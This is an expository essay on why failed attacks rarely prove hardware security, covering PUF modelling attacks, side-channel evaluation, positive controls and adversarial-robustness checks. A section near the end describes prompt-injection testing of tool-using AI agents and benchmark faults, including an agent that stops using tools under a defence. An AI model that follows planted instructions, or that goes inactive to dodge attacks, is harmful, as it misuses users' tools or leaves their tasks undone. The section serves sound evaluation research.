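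A test score doesn't show whether a function is hard for every efficient learner or only for the learners in the experiment. For example, two devices might each output the parity of a secret subset of 1,000 challenge bits, but one has no noise and the other flips a random quarter of its responses. A standard neural network would score about 50% on both. An attacker could use linear algebra to find the first device's subset from little more than 1,000 CRPs, and then predict every response. Someone who knew the second device's subset would predict 75% of its responses correctly, but no known algorithm could find that subset in a realistic amount of time.

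## Did the attacker have enough data, access and knowledge?

A suitable learning algorithm can still fail if researchers give it too little information. A real attacker may be able to collect more challenge-response pairs (CRPs) than the researchers did, measure something besides the responses, or know more about the design.

### How many CRPs an attack needs

Attacks on XOR arbiter PUFs tend to go from complete failure to almost complete success as the amount of training data increases. Gavra (2021), in *Developing New Deep Learning Methods to Break Strong Physical Unclonable Functions*, attacked a simulated five-chain device with 64 stages, making fifty attempts with each amount of data. An attempt counted as a success if the network reached 99% accuracy on unseen challenges. The first success came with 32,000 challenge-response pairs. With twice as many, 80% of attempts succeeded, and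 with three times as many, 96% did.

A well-configured network that reached 55% accuracy on unseen challenges almost always went on to reach 99%, so few results fell in between. In a typical failed run, an older type of network scored above 99% on its training data and below 55% on new challenges. Acharya and colleagues took almost the same scores as evidence of strong resistance. Once the older network's training accuracy was five percentage points above its accuracy on new challenges, it never recovered, so more data would have helped but longer training would not.

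Near the threshold, a few failed runs are weak evidence. If one run in fifty succeeds, five runs will all fail about 90% of the time. But an attacker needs only one success and can keep restarting. At that rate, 114 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Successful runs on five-chain devices took a few minutes at most on a desktop computer.

Gavra also looked for the thresholds of larger devices, using the older network, which other researchers had published in 2020, and a new one designed to need as little data as possible. The table shows how many CRPs each network needed to succeed in at least five of six runs. All the devices were simulated and had 64 stages.

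| Chains | 2020 network, average | Gavra's network, average | Gavra's network, range over five devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53,000 | 43,000 | 26,000–60,000 |
| 6 | 696,000 | 413,000 | 245,000–790,000 |
| 7 | 813,000 | 648,000 | 430,000–830,000 |
| 8 | 21.7 million | 3.96 million | 2.8–5.0 million |

The 2020 network's average for eight chains is probably too low. Gavra replaced two of the original five devices because the network could not model them with 75 million CRPs, the most that would fit in the computer's memory. An attacker whose computer had more memory, or whose program loaded the data in portions, could have used more CRPs.

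The amount of data an attack needs depends on the learning model as well as the device. Gavra's network needed 82% less data than the older network for eight chains, and between 19% and 41% less for the other sizes. It arranges the challenge bits in a cube and fills empty places with zeros. In a test on a 96-stage device, a slightly larger cube with more zeros gave a higher success rate.

Acharya and colleagues trained their learners on 56,000 CRPs. That would have been enough for Gavra's network to model most of the five-chain devices, but far too few for any of the six-chain ones. The resistor-capacitor circuit works differently and has only 32 challenge bits, so these thresholds don't apply to it directly. Its own threshold is unknown, so the five attacks that failed with 56,000 CRPs might have succeeded with a few hundred thousand.

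### Why published thresholds change

In *Neural-Network-Based Modeling Attacks on XOR Arbiter PUFs Revisited* (2021), Wisiol, Mursi and colleagues reimplemented several published attacks in the same software and compared them with logistic regression, the best-studied method. They found that neural networks could model larger XOR arbiter PUFs than before, and with "orders of magnitude" less data. The journal version, *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* (2022), reports a smaller reduction, about a factor of ten, for both real and simulated chips. A designer who had limited CRPs to just below the earlier figures would have had to lower that limit.

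Reimplementing an attack can also show that it needs more data than first reported. Gavra reports that Wisiol and colleagues found a bug in the program that generated the 2020 network's data. The bug set about a fifth of the simulated delays to zero, which presumably made the devices easier to model. On correctly simulated devices with five chains, the network needed 26% more CRPs than its designers had reported, and with eight chains it needed about thirteen times as many. The published results therefore made the larger devices look weaker than they were.

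Attackers can sometimes make up for having less data by using more computing time. Gavra reports that a neural network by Wisiol and colleagues modelled a ten-chain device from 119 million CRPs in 291 minutes. An improved version of logistic regression needed a billion CRPs but finished training in 41 minutes. A statement that an attack "needs" a certain number of CRPs is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the learner and the computing time.

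### When data are hard to collect

A PUF that is easy to model with enough data may still be safe if attackers can't get that data. *A Photonic Physically Unclonable Function's Resilience to Multiple-Valued Machine Learning Attacks* (Henderson, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for a PUF that uses light. A signal passes through tiny optical components on a chip, and small differences in their shape affect the output. The design takes 24-bit challenges and uses 24 copies of the optical circuit, each supplying one bit of the response. Collecting many challenge-response pairs from a real device is currently impractical, so the researchers attacked four simulated devices.

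Henderson and colleagues trained 6,600 models on between 10 and 100,000 CRPs each. With fewer than 1,000 CRPs, the models predicted response bits no better than chance on average. With 3,000, one of the most successful types of model was right about 55% of the time, and with 100,000, about 94%. They still conclude that the PUF is resilient, because an attacker should find it very difficult to collect even 1,000 accurate CRPs.

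Although there were 6,600 models, they all used almost the same neural network. They differed in which simulated device they attacked, the data they received, and the number bases used for challenges and responses. For example, one model might take the challenge in base 3 and predict the response in base 10. In 22 of the 33 combinations of bases, average accuracy stayed below 60% even with 100,000 CRPs. But converting between bases is easy, so an attacker would choose the combination that works best, and the failures of the others don't make the PUF safer.

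Averaging over the 24 response bits also hides some weaknesses. With only 300 CRPs, the models could predict one bit with 61% accuracy. That bit may have been biased, in which case predicting it would not help an attacker predict the others. Henderson and colleagues mention the more worrying possibility that an attacker could use an easily predicted bit to learn about harder ones.

They claim that the PUF resists these models as long as the attacker has fewer than about 1,000 CRPs. A claim like this is sound if something reliably keeps attackers below the limit for as long as the device is in use, and if the limit is low enough to hold against better attacks than the ones tested.

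Difficulty collecting CRPs in the laboratory is a weak reason to expect attackers to stay below the limit, because measuring equipment improves. At one reading per second, collecting 1,000 CRPs would take 17 minutes and 100,000 would take 28 hours. A device that permanently stopped answering after a fixed number of challenges would offer a better guarantee if attackers couldn't reset the counter. However, an attacker could then disable the device by sending that many challenges.

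Ferens and colleagues point out that an attacker can collect CRPs by eavesdropping on ordinary use as well as by querying the device. If the verifier sent five challenges for each authentication, an eavesdropper would have 1,000 CRPs after 200 authentications. If CRPs are hard for everyone to collect, the owner will also have few to use for authentication. If special equipment makes collection easy for the owner, the designer has to explain why an attacker couldn't use the same equipment.

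A limit of 1,000 CRPs also leaves little margin if someone finds a better attack. It comes from one type of network, which learned from challenges and responses without the equations behind the simulation. If a better attack needed only a tenth as many CRPs, as happened with XOR arbiter PUFs, the safe limit would be about 100 CRPs, or 20 authentications. The photonic PUF might be suitable for a device that identifies itself only a few times, but Henderson and colleagues' experiments don't support using it for a door lock that people open every day.

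### Signals the test leaves out

An attacker may also be able to measure how repeatable the responses are. An experiment that records each response once, or keeps only responses that never change, doesn't give the learner this information. An unstable response shows that the race in an arbiter PUF was close, and it is even more useful to an attacker in an XOR arbiter PUF.

A learner given only the combined response has to model all the chains together. But a close race in any one chain can make the combined response unstable, whatever the other chains do, so repeatability reveals information about individual chains that the XOR was supposed to hide.

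Becker (2015), in *The Gap Between Promise and Reality*, used this signal to attack the chains separately. Becker studied a commercial radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag with a built-in PUF. An ordinary modelling attack was enough to clone the tag as sold. It used measurements from four runs of the tag's authentication protocol, which took less than a fifth of a second to collect. Configuring the tags as XOR PUFs would have made them harder to attack, and researchers had considered some XOR PUFs infeasible to model. Becker showed that the new attack could break those as well.

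The earlier assessments were wrong about attackers who could measure repeatability, though they may have been right about attackers who had only one response per challenge. Someone holding the device can usually measure repeatability by sending the same challenge several times, but an eavesdropper may not be able to if the verifier never reuses a challenge. A claim of resistance should therefore specify how many CRPs the attacker has and whether the attacker can repeat challenges.

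Becker's result also shows that noise can help an attacker. Noise lowers the best accuracy a model can reach, but it also produces the signal that this attack relies on, so the attack would fail on a perfectly reliable device. Simulated PUFs without noise are useful for studying other attacks, but they can't show whether a real device is vulnerable to this one.

Power draw and timing can reveal the hidden outputs more directly. *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels* describes measurements that give the attacker information about how many chains output a 1 before the XOR combines them. With eight chains, for example, a total of 0 or 8 would reveal every chain's output, and other totals would narrow the possibilities.

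The effort of a modelling attack that uses only challenge-response pairs (CRPs) grows exponentially with the number of chains. If the attacker also has the power and timing information, the computing time and the number of CRPs needed grow only polynomially. The data thresholds for five to eight chains in Gavra's experiments therefore apply only to attackers who lack that information. The results of the resistor-capacitor study are limited in the same way, because its learners also received only challenges and responses.

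### What an informed evaluator can find

An attacker with plenty of data and good access can still fail for lack of knowledge. *How to Fool a Black Box Machine Learning Based Side-Channel Security Evaluation* (Bertrand Van Ouytsel, Bronchain and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a device that runs two copies of AES at the same time. One copy uses the real key and is protected against side-channel attacks, while the other uses a decoy key and is unprotected. The relation between the two keys is fixed on any one device but differs from device to device.

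The protected copy uses masking, which combines each secret value with a fresh random number so that the chip handles two random-looking parts, called shares. Suppose the secret is a single bit and the power draw equals the number of 1s in the two shares. If the bit is 0, the shares are both 0 or both 1, so the power draw is 0 or 2. If the bit is 1, exactly one share is 1, so the power draw is 1. The average is 1 in both cases, so an attacker can't learn the bit from the average, but can learn it from the variance, because the power draw varies only when the bit is 0. With noisy measurements, this takes much more data than an attack on an unprotected chip.

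The black-box evaluators in the study did not know how the device worked. They trained a neural network and a random forest to recognise a value that AES computes from the message and the key. In simulation, they took 2,000 measurements from a training device for each of the 256 possible values, or 512,000 in total. They then tried to find a second device's key using up to 30,000 measurements, and repeated this for 20 different keys. They had chosen both models' settings by trying them on ordinary masked and unmasked implementations, so the settings were not obviously unsuitable.

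Neither learner found the real key. The decoy affected the power draw more strongly and was easier to model. On the training device, the relation between the decoy and the real key never changed, so the real key could be reliably predicted from the decoy. The relation was different on the second device, but the learners still applied the one from the training device and produced a wrong key.

The informed evaluator knew that a masked copy handled the real key. They measured how the variance of the power draw depended on the secret value on the training device, then looked for the key that best explained the variance on the second device. This method uses a simple correlation, without machine learning. The decoy mainly affects the average power draw, which the method does not use. The evaluator easily recovered the real key within the same 30,000 measurements.

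The researchers repeated the comparison on a reprogrammable chip, with up to about 100,000 measurements. They examined the chip's power draw at two moments in its operation, one noisier than the other. Only the informed evaluator found the key at the noisier moment. At the less noisy one, the two learners ranked the real key noticeably higher than before but still did not fully recover it. The researchers suggest that the decoy is less dominant with less noise because the variance becomes almost as easy to exploit as the average.

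Further simulations showed what the learners had lacked. The table shows how well they performed after training on several devices, each with its own relation between the keys.

| Training devices | Result for the two learners |
|---|---|
| One, with a different relation from the target's | Settled on a wrong key |
| Ten, none with the target's relation | Ranked the real key about 70th of 256 on average, against 128th by chance |
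| Ten, including one with the target's relation | Found the real key |
| All 256 possible relations | Found the real key, with more measurements |

When the training devices covered every relation, the decoy became random noise and only the real key helped with prediction. The learners could therefore find the key when the training data separated it from the decoy. But an evaluator who didn't know about the decoy would have had little reason to collect data from so many devices.

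An evaluator who looked only at the rank of the real key would also have missed that the learners consistently settled on the same wrong key. Learners that find no information in the measurements should not do this. In this case, they had detected a strong signal but derived the wrong key from it. Checking whether a failed attack keeps giving the same wrong answer could reveal such a problem, but not its cause.

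Bertrand Van Ouytsel and colleagues accept that their device is somewhat artificial, since manufacturers rarely set out only to fool an evaluation. They don't recommend it as a defence, because an informed attacker can break it. They worry that manufacturers might design products to pass black-box tests instead of to withstand the strongest attacks. They cite earlier work on realistic devices, where black-box evaluation was possible but much less efficient than informed evaluation. The experiment proves that an uninformed test can fail to break an insecure device, but it doesn't show how often this happens with commercial products.

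### Assuming the attacker knows the design

Cryptographers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except the key. This is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. An employee can reveal a design, and anyone who buys a product can take it apart. A leaked key is also easier to replace than a leaked design, which may require replacing every device.

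In a PUF, the manufacturing differences serve as the key. Under the principle, the attacker may therefore know the circuit and the formula that describes it, but not the delays in a particular chip. An evaluation that follows the principle would give the learner the best available formula and input representation, as attacks on arbiter PUFs do when they calculate the Φ's.

The principle doesn't forbid secret wiring. Zhuang and colleagues' defence relies on a secret rearrangement of the challenge bits. An attacker who took one chip apart could use what they learned against every other chip with the same arrangement. The designer could reasonably count the arrangement as secret if each chip had its own random one, because it would then be part of the key. The designer would still have to show that an attacker couldn't work it out from the chip's responses or by examining the chip.

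Henderson and colleagues consider a similar defence. Their models did worst when challenges were in base 3, so they suggest that using base 3 in the device might make it harder to attack. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about this and had enough CRPs could convert the data to base 2 before training. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows how the device works, so using base 3 adds almost nothing to its security.

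One argument for black-box testing is that it is cheap. Bertrand Van Ouytsel and colleagues note that certifying cryptographic products takes a lot of time and money, and that machine learning is attractive because it can adapt to a device whose workings the evaluator doesn't know. Black-box testing may also be a buyer's only option if the manufacturer won't disclose the design. Many real attackers will know no more than a black-box evaluator, and secrecy at least makes more work for them.

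Black-box tests can still catch serious flaws. If a standard learner recovers the key of an unprotected chip, the evaluator can reject the chip without studying its design, because an informed attacker could run the same attack. Such a test is a good first screen but a poor final one, particularly for a product sold in large numbers, because one attacker can study the design for months and share the results with others, who then need only a few measurements to attack each device.

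An evaluator can also be stronger than a real attacker in one respect and weaker in another. The black-box evaluators in the decoy experiment had full control of a training device and half a million labelled measurements, which many real attackers could not obtain. They still missed a key that someone who knew about the masking could find with a correlation. More measurements from the same training device would not have helped, because the decoy would have predicted the real key just as reliably in all of them.

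## Would the attack have found a weakness that was there?

A positive control is a run of the same attack on a target with a known weakness. Medical laboratories similarly test a sample known to contain a virus alongside the patients' samples. If the test misses the virus in that sample, the laboratory can't rely on the patients' negative results. A failed attack needs the same check, because an attack that can't break anything will fail whether or not the device is secure. A control can reveal an unsuitable learner, a shortage of data or a programming error, since any of these will usually make the attack fail on the weak target too.

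### A control for a PUF experiment

The arbiter PUF is a natural control, because attackers can model it from a few thousand CRPs. To match the resistor-capacitor study, an experimenter could simulate 32 arbiter PUFs that receive the same 32-bit challenge and each supply one bit of the response. They would generate 80,000 CRPs, flip some response bits to imitate the real device's noise, split the data in the study's proportions, and train the study's five learners to 100% training accuracy.

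The control has to get the same treatment as the new device. Acharya and colleagues trained their learners on the raw challenge bits, so the control should use raw bits too. If the experimenter calculated the Φ's for the arbiter PUFs, the learners would have help that they lacked on the new circuit. Similarly, if someone spends a week tuning a learner for arbiter PUFs, they should spend a week tuning it for the new device.

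If the five learners scored about 50% on the simulated arbiter PUFs, their failure on the resistor-capacitor circuit would not be evidence that the circuit is secure, because they would have failed on an easy target too. If they scored above 90%, their failure would show that the new circuit is harder for them than an arbiter PUF. The experimenter could then try XOR arbiter PUFs with two chains, three chains and so on until the learners failed. This comparison might show, for example, that the new device resists this attack better than a three-chain XOR arbiter PUF does.

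The experimenter can also replace one of the 32 recorded response bits with a known function of the challenge. The planted bit then passes through the same files and code as the real ones. The experimenter can make the rule hold for only 70% or 60% of challenges to find out how weak a pattern the learners can detect. Neither control would reveal a fault in the measuring equipment. To detect one, the experimenter would need to measure a physical arbiter PUF with the same equipment.

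Acharya and colleagues report no such run. They compare their 50–53% with scores for four older designs: above 90% for the arbiter PUF, 70–85% for the XOR arbiter PUF, 65–80% for the feed-forward arbiter PUF, and 60–75% for the ring-oscillator PUF, which compares the speeds of oscillating circuits. They cite papers from 2005, 2007 and 2010 for these scores. The attacks on the older designs used different learners, and probably different amounts of data and tuning, so the comparison doesn't show that the new circuit caused the lower score.

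The older scores are also hard to reconcile with one of the cited papers. Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, report that their model of a PUF "behaves indistinguishably from the original PUF on almost all CRPs". That is much more accurate than the 70–85% listed for the XOR arbiter PUF. They also broke ring-oscillator PUFs of any size, which the comparison rates as moderately resistant. Nobody has shown how the five learners in the resistor-capacitor study would perform on any of these devices.

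Some designers test old and new devices together. The literature review in *Attacks on Lightweight Hardware-Based Security Primitives* (2020) mentions a PUF that resisted support vector machines, logistic regression and neural networks better than an arbiter PUF and a three-chain XOR arbiter PUF did. If the attacks predicted the older devices' responses well, those devices served as positive controls. For another design, the evidence the review reports is a neural network's accuracy of close to 50%.

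### Sanity checks for attacks on image classifiers

Researchers who try to protect image classifiers face the same problem. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture of a cat by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The usual attack calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, changes the pixels slightly to increase that error, and repeats. To evaluate a defence, researchers report its robust accuracy, the share of images the defended classifier still labels correctly when an attacker can change each pixel by up to a set limit.

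A high robust accuracy means that many attacks failed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how researchers apply them, and suggests ways to find such errors. For example, an attack with no limit on how much it changes an image must always succeed, because it could replace the image with a picture of something else. Even a limit of half the brightness range lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier should do better than random guessing. Raising the limit should never make an attack less successful, and an attack with many steps should beat one with a single step.

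Other checks compare attackers or targets. An attacker who can see inside the classifier should do at least as well as one who sees only its answers. If a defence relies on randomness, the attack should succeed once the researchers fix the random choices. Researchers can also attack the classifier with the defence removed, or try a new attack on a deliberately weak classifier.

Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some useless defences to satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest known defences don't.

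A PUF experiment has a rough equivalent of the unlimited attack. The experimenter adds the correct response to the learner's input, and any working learner should then score close to 100% on the test set. If it doesn't, the code probably has a fault. This check takes little effort, but it can't show that the learner would find a realistic pattern.

### Planting a weakness in the defence

A defence can disrupt the search for adversarial examples without removing them, so an attack that breaks an ordinary classifier may fail on a defended one. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) therefore plant a weakness in the defended classifier itself and change as little else as possible.

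The researchers start with one image and make two sets of altered copies, one well inside the attacker's limit and the other exactly at it. They retrain only the last layer of the classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every copy at the limit is an adversarial example, because the attacker is allowed to make it and the classifier gives it a different answer from the original image. They then run the original attack on the modified classifier and repeat the procedure for many images. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and an attack needs 0.95 to pass. They also measure how often random search succeeds with about the same number of tries, since a test that random search can pass is too easy.

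The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. Nobody had broken the other two, so Zimmermann and colleagues examined how their designers had tested them.

In one of these evaluations, the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. Because of an error in the code, part of the classifier kept changing during the attack. The researchers fixed the error and gave the attack 75 steps instead of 20. The attack then found the planted examples every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

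The other defence used a detector to reject manipulated images, but the original attack ignored the detector. That attack scored 0.26 at finding planted examples that the detector would miss, and 0.63 at finding ones that the detector would catch. A new attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

A low test score doesn't prove that a defence is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a low score to an error in a proof, which leaves open whether the theorem is true. A low score also doesn't cast doubt on an attack that succeeds. For four of the 13 defences, the attack that broke the defence failed the test. All 13 defences were weak, so the study can't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a strong one.

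The planted weakness also has to be hard enough to find. On one defence, three attacks left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the planted examples became rarer, the two weaker attacks found them less often, while the strongest still found one every time. An easier test might not have shown this difference. An attack's test score also estimates its chance of finding this kind of weakness, which affects how much weight its failure deserves.

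### Signs that an attack has malfunctioned

Researchers can also check the attack for technical faults. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, define six signs:

- The gradient is zero, or the program can't calculate it.
- The classifier's error changes so erratically from point to point that the gradient is a poor guide.
- The attack finds an adversarial example along the way but returns its last attempt, which isn't one.
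- The attack stops while it is still making progress.
- The attack fools a simplified stand-in for the classifier but not the classifier itself.
- The attack fails even with no limit on its changes.

A standard attack in the four most widely used software libraries wrongly returned only its last attempt. The table shows the results after the researchers repaired the attacks on seven defences and tested each defence on 100 images.

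| Defence | Signs in the original attack | Robust accuracy before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | No usable gradient; unlimited attack failed | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Erratic error; success overlooked; stopped early; unlimited attack failed | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Erratic error; success overlooked; stopped early | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Stopped early; unlimited attack failed | 48% | 0% |
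| Adversarial-example detector | Stopped early; unlimited attack failed | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Fooled only the stand-in | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Stopped early; unlimited attack failed | 75% | 3% |

The ensemble's designers had attacked it with only 10 steps, and increasing this to 100 reduced its robust accuracy from 48% to 0%. Pintor and colleagues also attacked a classifier trained on adversarial examples. Its robust accuracy was also 48%, but the attack showed no signs of malfunction. Because the two scores were the same, it took a check on the attack to find that the ensemble's was wrong.

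Even a good standard attack needs these checks. Pintor and colleagues tried two versions of an attack that adjusts its own step size. Against defensive distillation, one left a robust accuracy of 99% and the other 0%. They then ran both versions on six more recent defences. Even with no limit on how much it could change the images, each version failed on at least two of the ten images tried for every defence. This doesn't prove that the six defences are weak, but their scores of 47% to 90% may be too high. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may succeed even if none of the six signs appears.

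### Attacks that never reached the target

Recent audits have found a more basic fault in security tests of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and databases. In these tests, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent is meant to read, and the benchmark measures how often the agent follows them. If the text never reaches the agent, the attack fails even if the agent is vulnerable.

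*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) studied a benchmark with 400 test cases that records every attack as either a success or a failure. In four of the paper's runs, the software sent requests in a format that the models couldn't accept, and the server rejected all 400. The benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible result, although no request had reached a model.

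The fault is harder to notice when it affects only some cases. One defence put markers around the user's task, which caused one model's server to reject between 64 and 71 of the 400 requests, compared with four without the defence. The reported attack success rate was 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without it, so the defence seemed to make no difference. But on the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, attacks succeeded 35.6% of the time with the defence and 30.3% without it. Bounite and Iklassov recommend a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that measured nothing. They also note that with only two verdicts, someone who wants a defence to look good benefits if it causes requests to fail.

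An undelivered attack doesn't always make an agent look safer. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) examined a suite of 43 attacks. The suite inserted the attacker's text only if the description of where to put it matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise, it inserted nothing and gave no warning. It never delivered 39 of the 43 texts but counted all 43 as trials.

The suite also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's task required that tool. Together, the two faults gave one small model an attack success rate of 62.8%. When Shaw delivered every attack and checked what the agent did with its tools, the rate was 0%. The model opened the planted text in 41 of the 43 cases but did not follow it. Shaw adds that cruder attacks, or ones designed for this model, might still succeed.

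An agent can also resist an attack by doing nothing. Shaw gave four models ten trivial tasks that required tools. Three used the tools correctly every time, while the fourth wrote text and never called a tool. An attack that relies on misusing tools can't succeed against that model, so Shaw classifies its security as unmeasurable. The ten tasks are a positive control for the agent, because they show whether it can do the kind of thing the attacker wants.

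Defences can also make an agent inactive. Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence that adds a warning to the user's task. With one model, it reduced the attack success rate by about 25 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of cases in which the agent used any tool from 94.6% to 40.8%. In 76 of the 110 attacks it stopped, the agent made no tool calls. The defence still seemed to help when the agent did act, since the attack success rate in those cases fell from 32.8% to 11.9%. With another model, the task markers also appeared to stop attacks, but the success rate did not fall when the agent acted.

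*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same caution to automated services that test agents by attacking them. It records failed runs separately from completed ones and checks each outcome against the application's own records. If a completed run finds no violation, the paper concludes only that the service did not demonstrate that attack under those conditions.

### Proving that a refusal was correct

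A target may reject an attack that reaches it for an unrelated reason. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes this problem in evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products. Evaluators spend much of their time giving devices input that the devices should refuse, such as digital certificates with deliberate flaws. A device that rejects a flawed certificate because of some other error hasn't passed the test.

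The reason for a refusal can be hard to document. Suppose an evaluator enters the wrong password when trying to log in to a device over SSH, an encrypted protocol for remote access. A recording of the network traffic shows an encrypted exchange and then a closed connection, but not why the connection closed. The evaluator's screen doesn't display the password, so the evidence depends partly on the evaluator's notes. A successful login is much easier to prove, because the recording shows that the connection was established.

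A positive control would also help. If the evaluator logs in with the correct password just before and just after the failed attempt, and changes nothing else, a network fault is unlikely to explain the failure.

Some refusals are also hard to trigger. A device may be designed to detect a failure in its source of random numbers, but evaluators often cannot cause that failure from outside. They then have to test a version that the manufacturer has modified for the purpose, which differs slightly from the product customers buy. Patel draws on public documents and on experience at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and makes no claim about how often these problems occur.

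### Weaknesses that a control doesn't contain

A control shows only that an attack can find the kind of weakness that was planted. Two of the 13 flawed evaluations passed Zimmermann and colleagues' test. In one case the test was too easy, because random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack pushed the classifier away from its original answer even when that answer was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test missed this fault because its modified classifier always started with the right answer.

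The choice of control matters just as much for PUFs. A set of neural networks and decision trees might model every simulated arbiter PUF and still fail on a parity device that linear algebra can easily break. Fei and colleagues point out that researchers tailor each attack to a particular PUF. Success on an arbiter PUF is therefore weak evidence that the same attack would find a flaw in a circuit of resistors and capacitors. Controls with different weaknesses would cover more possibilities, but designers can only plant weaknesses they have thought of. The black-box evaluators in the decoy experiment, for example, had tuned their learners on chips without a decoy.

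## What happened to earlier claims of resistance

Designers sometimes test a PUF against every attack they know, confirm that the same attacks break weaker devices, and still see their claim of resistance refuted within months. The interpose PUF is a well-documented case. It consists of two XOR arbiter PUFs. The upper one has x chains and responds to the challenge first. Its response is inserted as an extra bit in the middle of the challenge for the lower one, which has y chains and produces the output. An attacker sees the challenge and the output but not the extra bit.

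### The case for the interpose PUF

In August 2019, *The Interpose PUF*, by Nguyen, Sahoo and colleagues, presented its design as secure against all known machine-learning attacks. They particularly wanted to stop Becker's attack, which uses the repeatability of responses to model each chain of an XOR arbiter PUF separately.

They simulated a (3, 3) version, with three chains in each part, and attacked it in three ways with 200,000 training examples each. The average accuracies were 48.0%, 49.0% and 52.9%. The same attacks scored between 73% and 82% on a (1, 1) version, which served as a positive control but was very easy to attack. Two of the three attacks used an evolution strategy, which also scored only about 50% on a four-chain XOR arbiter PUF with 200,000 CRPs, while logistic regression reached 98% with 12,000. *Combining Optimization Objectives* (Tobisch, Aghaie and Becker, 2021) reports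 that a neural network modeled a (4, 4) version with more than 97% accuracy from 319,000 CRPs.

Nguyen and colleagues relied more on theory than on these tests. Changing the extra bit changes the output for about half of all challenges. For that half, all x + y chains affect the output, and for the other half only the y lower chains do. On average, the number of chains that matter is

y + x/2

Logistic regression, the strongest known attack on XOR arbiter PUFs that didn't use repeatability, had broken 64-stage devices with up to nine chains. The designers therefore recommended a (1, 10) version of their device, which they considered equivalent to an XOR arbiter PUF with 10.5 chains.

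They also argued that logistic regression, which relies on gradients, could not model the whole device. The extra bit jumps between 0 and 1, so small changes to the upper chains' weights usually have no effect on it. An attacker could leave out the upper PUF and replace the extra bit with a constant, but the resulting model would be at most 75% accurate.

### How the claim failed

*Splitting the Interpose PUF* (Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model with 75% accuracy can contain almost everything an attacker needs to know about the lower PUF. Three of the eight researchers had helped design the interpose PUF. The group submitted the first version of the paper to a public archive in December 2019, about four months after the design appeared.

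Suppose an attacker fills in the extra bit at random. For half of the challenges the bit makes no difference, and for the other half the guess is right half the time, so three quarters of the training examples are correct. The wrong examples are unlikely to fit any XOR arbiter PUF, so the best-fitting model closely resembles the real lower PUF. That model still predicts the device's output poorly, because the extra bit is missing. The attacker then tries both values of the extra bit in the model. Where they lead to different outputs, the recorded output shows which value the upper PUF probably gave. The attacker trains a model of the upper PUF on these values and can then use each model to improve the other.

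The difficulty of this attack depends on the larger of x and y, so an (8, 8) version is about as hard to model as an XOR arbiter PUF with eight chains, rather than 12 as the earlier formula gives. Wisiol and colleagues modelled simulated devices up to (8, 8) and (1, 9) with more than 95% accuracy. The largest required up to 750 million CRPs and eight weeks of computing. A device that answers a million challenges per second would supply that many CRPs in 12.5 minutes. The recommended (1, 10) version was still just beyond what they could model.

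The researchers also tried five modified designs. A standard neural network modelled all five, and each was easier to model than an original interpose PUF of similar size. They point out that a low score doesn't prove resistance even to the learner that produced it.

The claim about repeatability lasted somewhat longer. Nguyen and colleagues had argued that Becker's attack works only if all chains contribute equally to the instability of the output. In the interpose PUF, an upper chain contributes about half as much as a lower one. When they ran the attack on a (1, 1) version, the resulting model of the upper chain was 51% accurate.

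Tobisch and colleagues, who included Becker, found that unequal contributions make some chains harder to find but don't hide them. They ran the attack 1,000 times on a simulated (4, 4) version. It found one of the eight chains in 831 runs and the hardest chain in two. They then developed an attack that looks for all the chains at once, penalises models that find the same chain twice, and uses the responses as well as their repeatability. It modelled (1, 10) versions with fewer than ten million measurements. Their paper, which appeared in February 2021, 18 months after the original claim, also gives a formula for the interpose PUF with usable gradients. The earlier argument had seemed to rule out such a formula, although logistic regression with it worked well only for small versions.

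Nguyen and colleagues' theory therefore covered a narrower set of attacks than their conclusion. The number of chains that affect the output is a measure of difficulty only if an attacker has to model them all together. The argument about gradients applied to only one way of writing the device's formula. Both refutations used simulated devices. In the experiments described earlier, Aghaie and Moradi found that slight biases in real chips can disrupt the splitting attack.

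### Other PUFs

Several other PUF designs, most of them older, also seemed secure for a few years. The table shows when designers presented some of them and when researchers first reported modelling them. The dates come from Wisiol et al., Nguyen et al. and Fei et al.

| Design | Presented | First modelled | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward arbiter PUF | 2004 | 2010 | 6 |
| XOR arbiter PUF | 2007 | 2010 | 3 |
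| Lightweight Secure PUF | 2008 | 2010 | 2 |
| Bistable-ring PUF | 2011 | 2014 | 3 |
| Current-mirror PUF | 2014 | 2016 | 2 |
| Heterogeneous feed-forward PUF | 2020 | 2024 | 4 |

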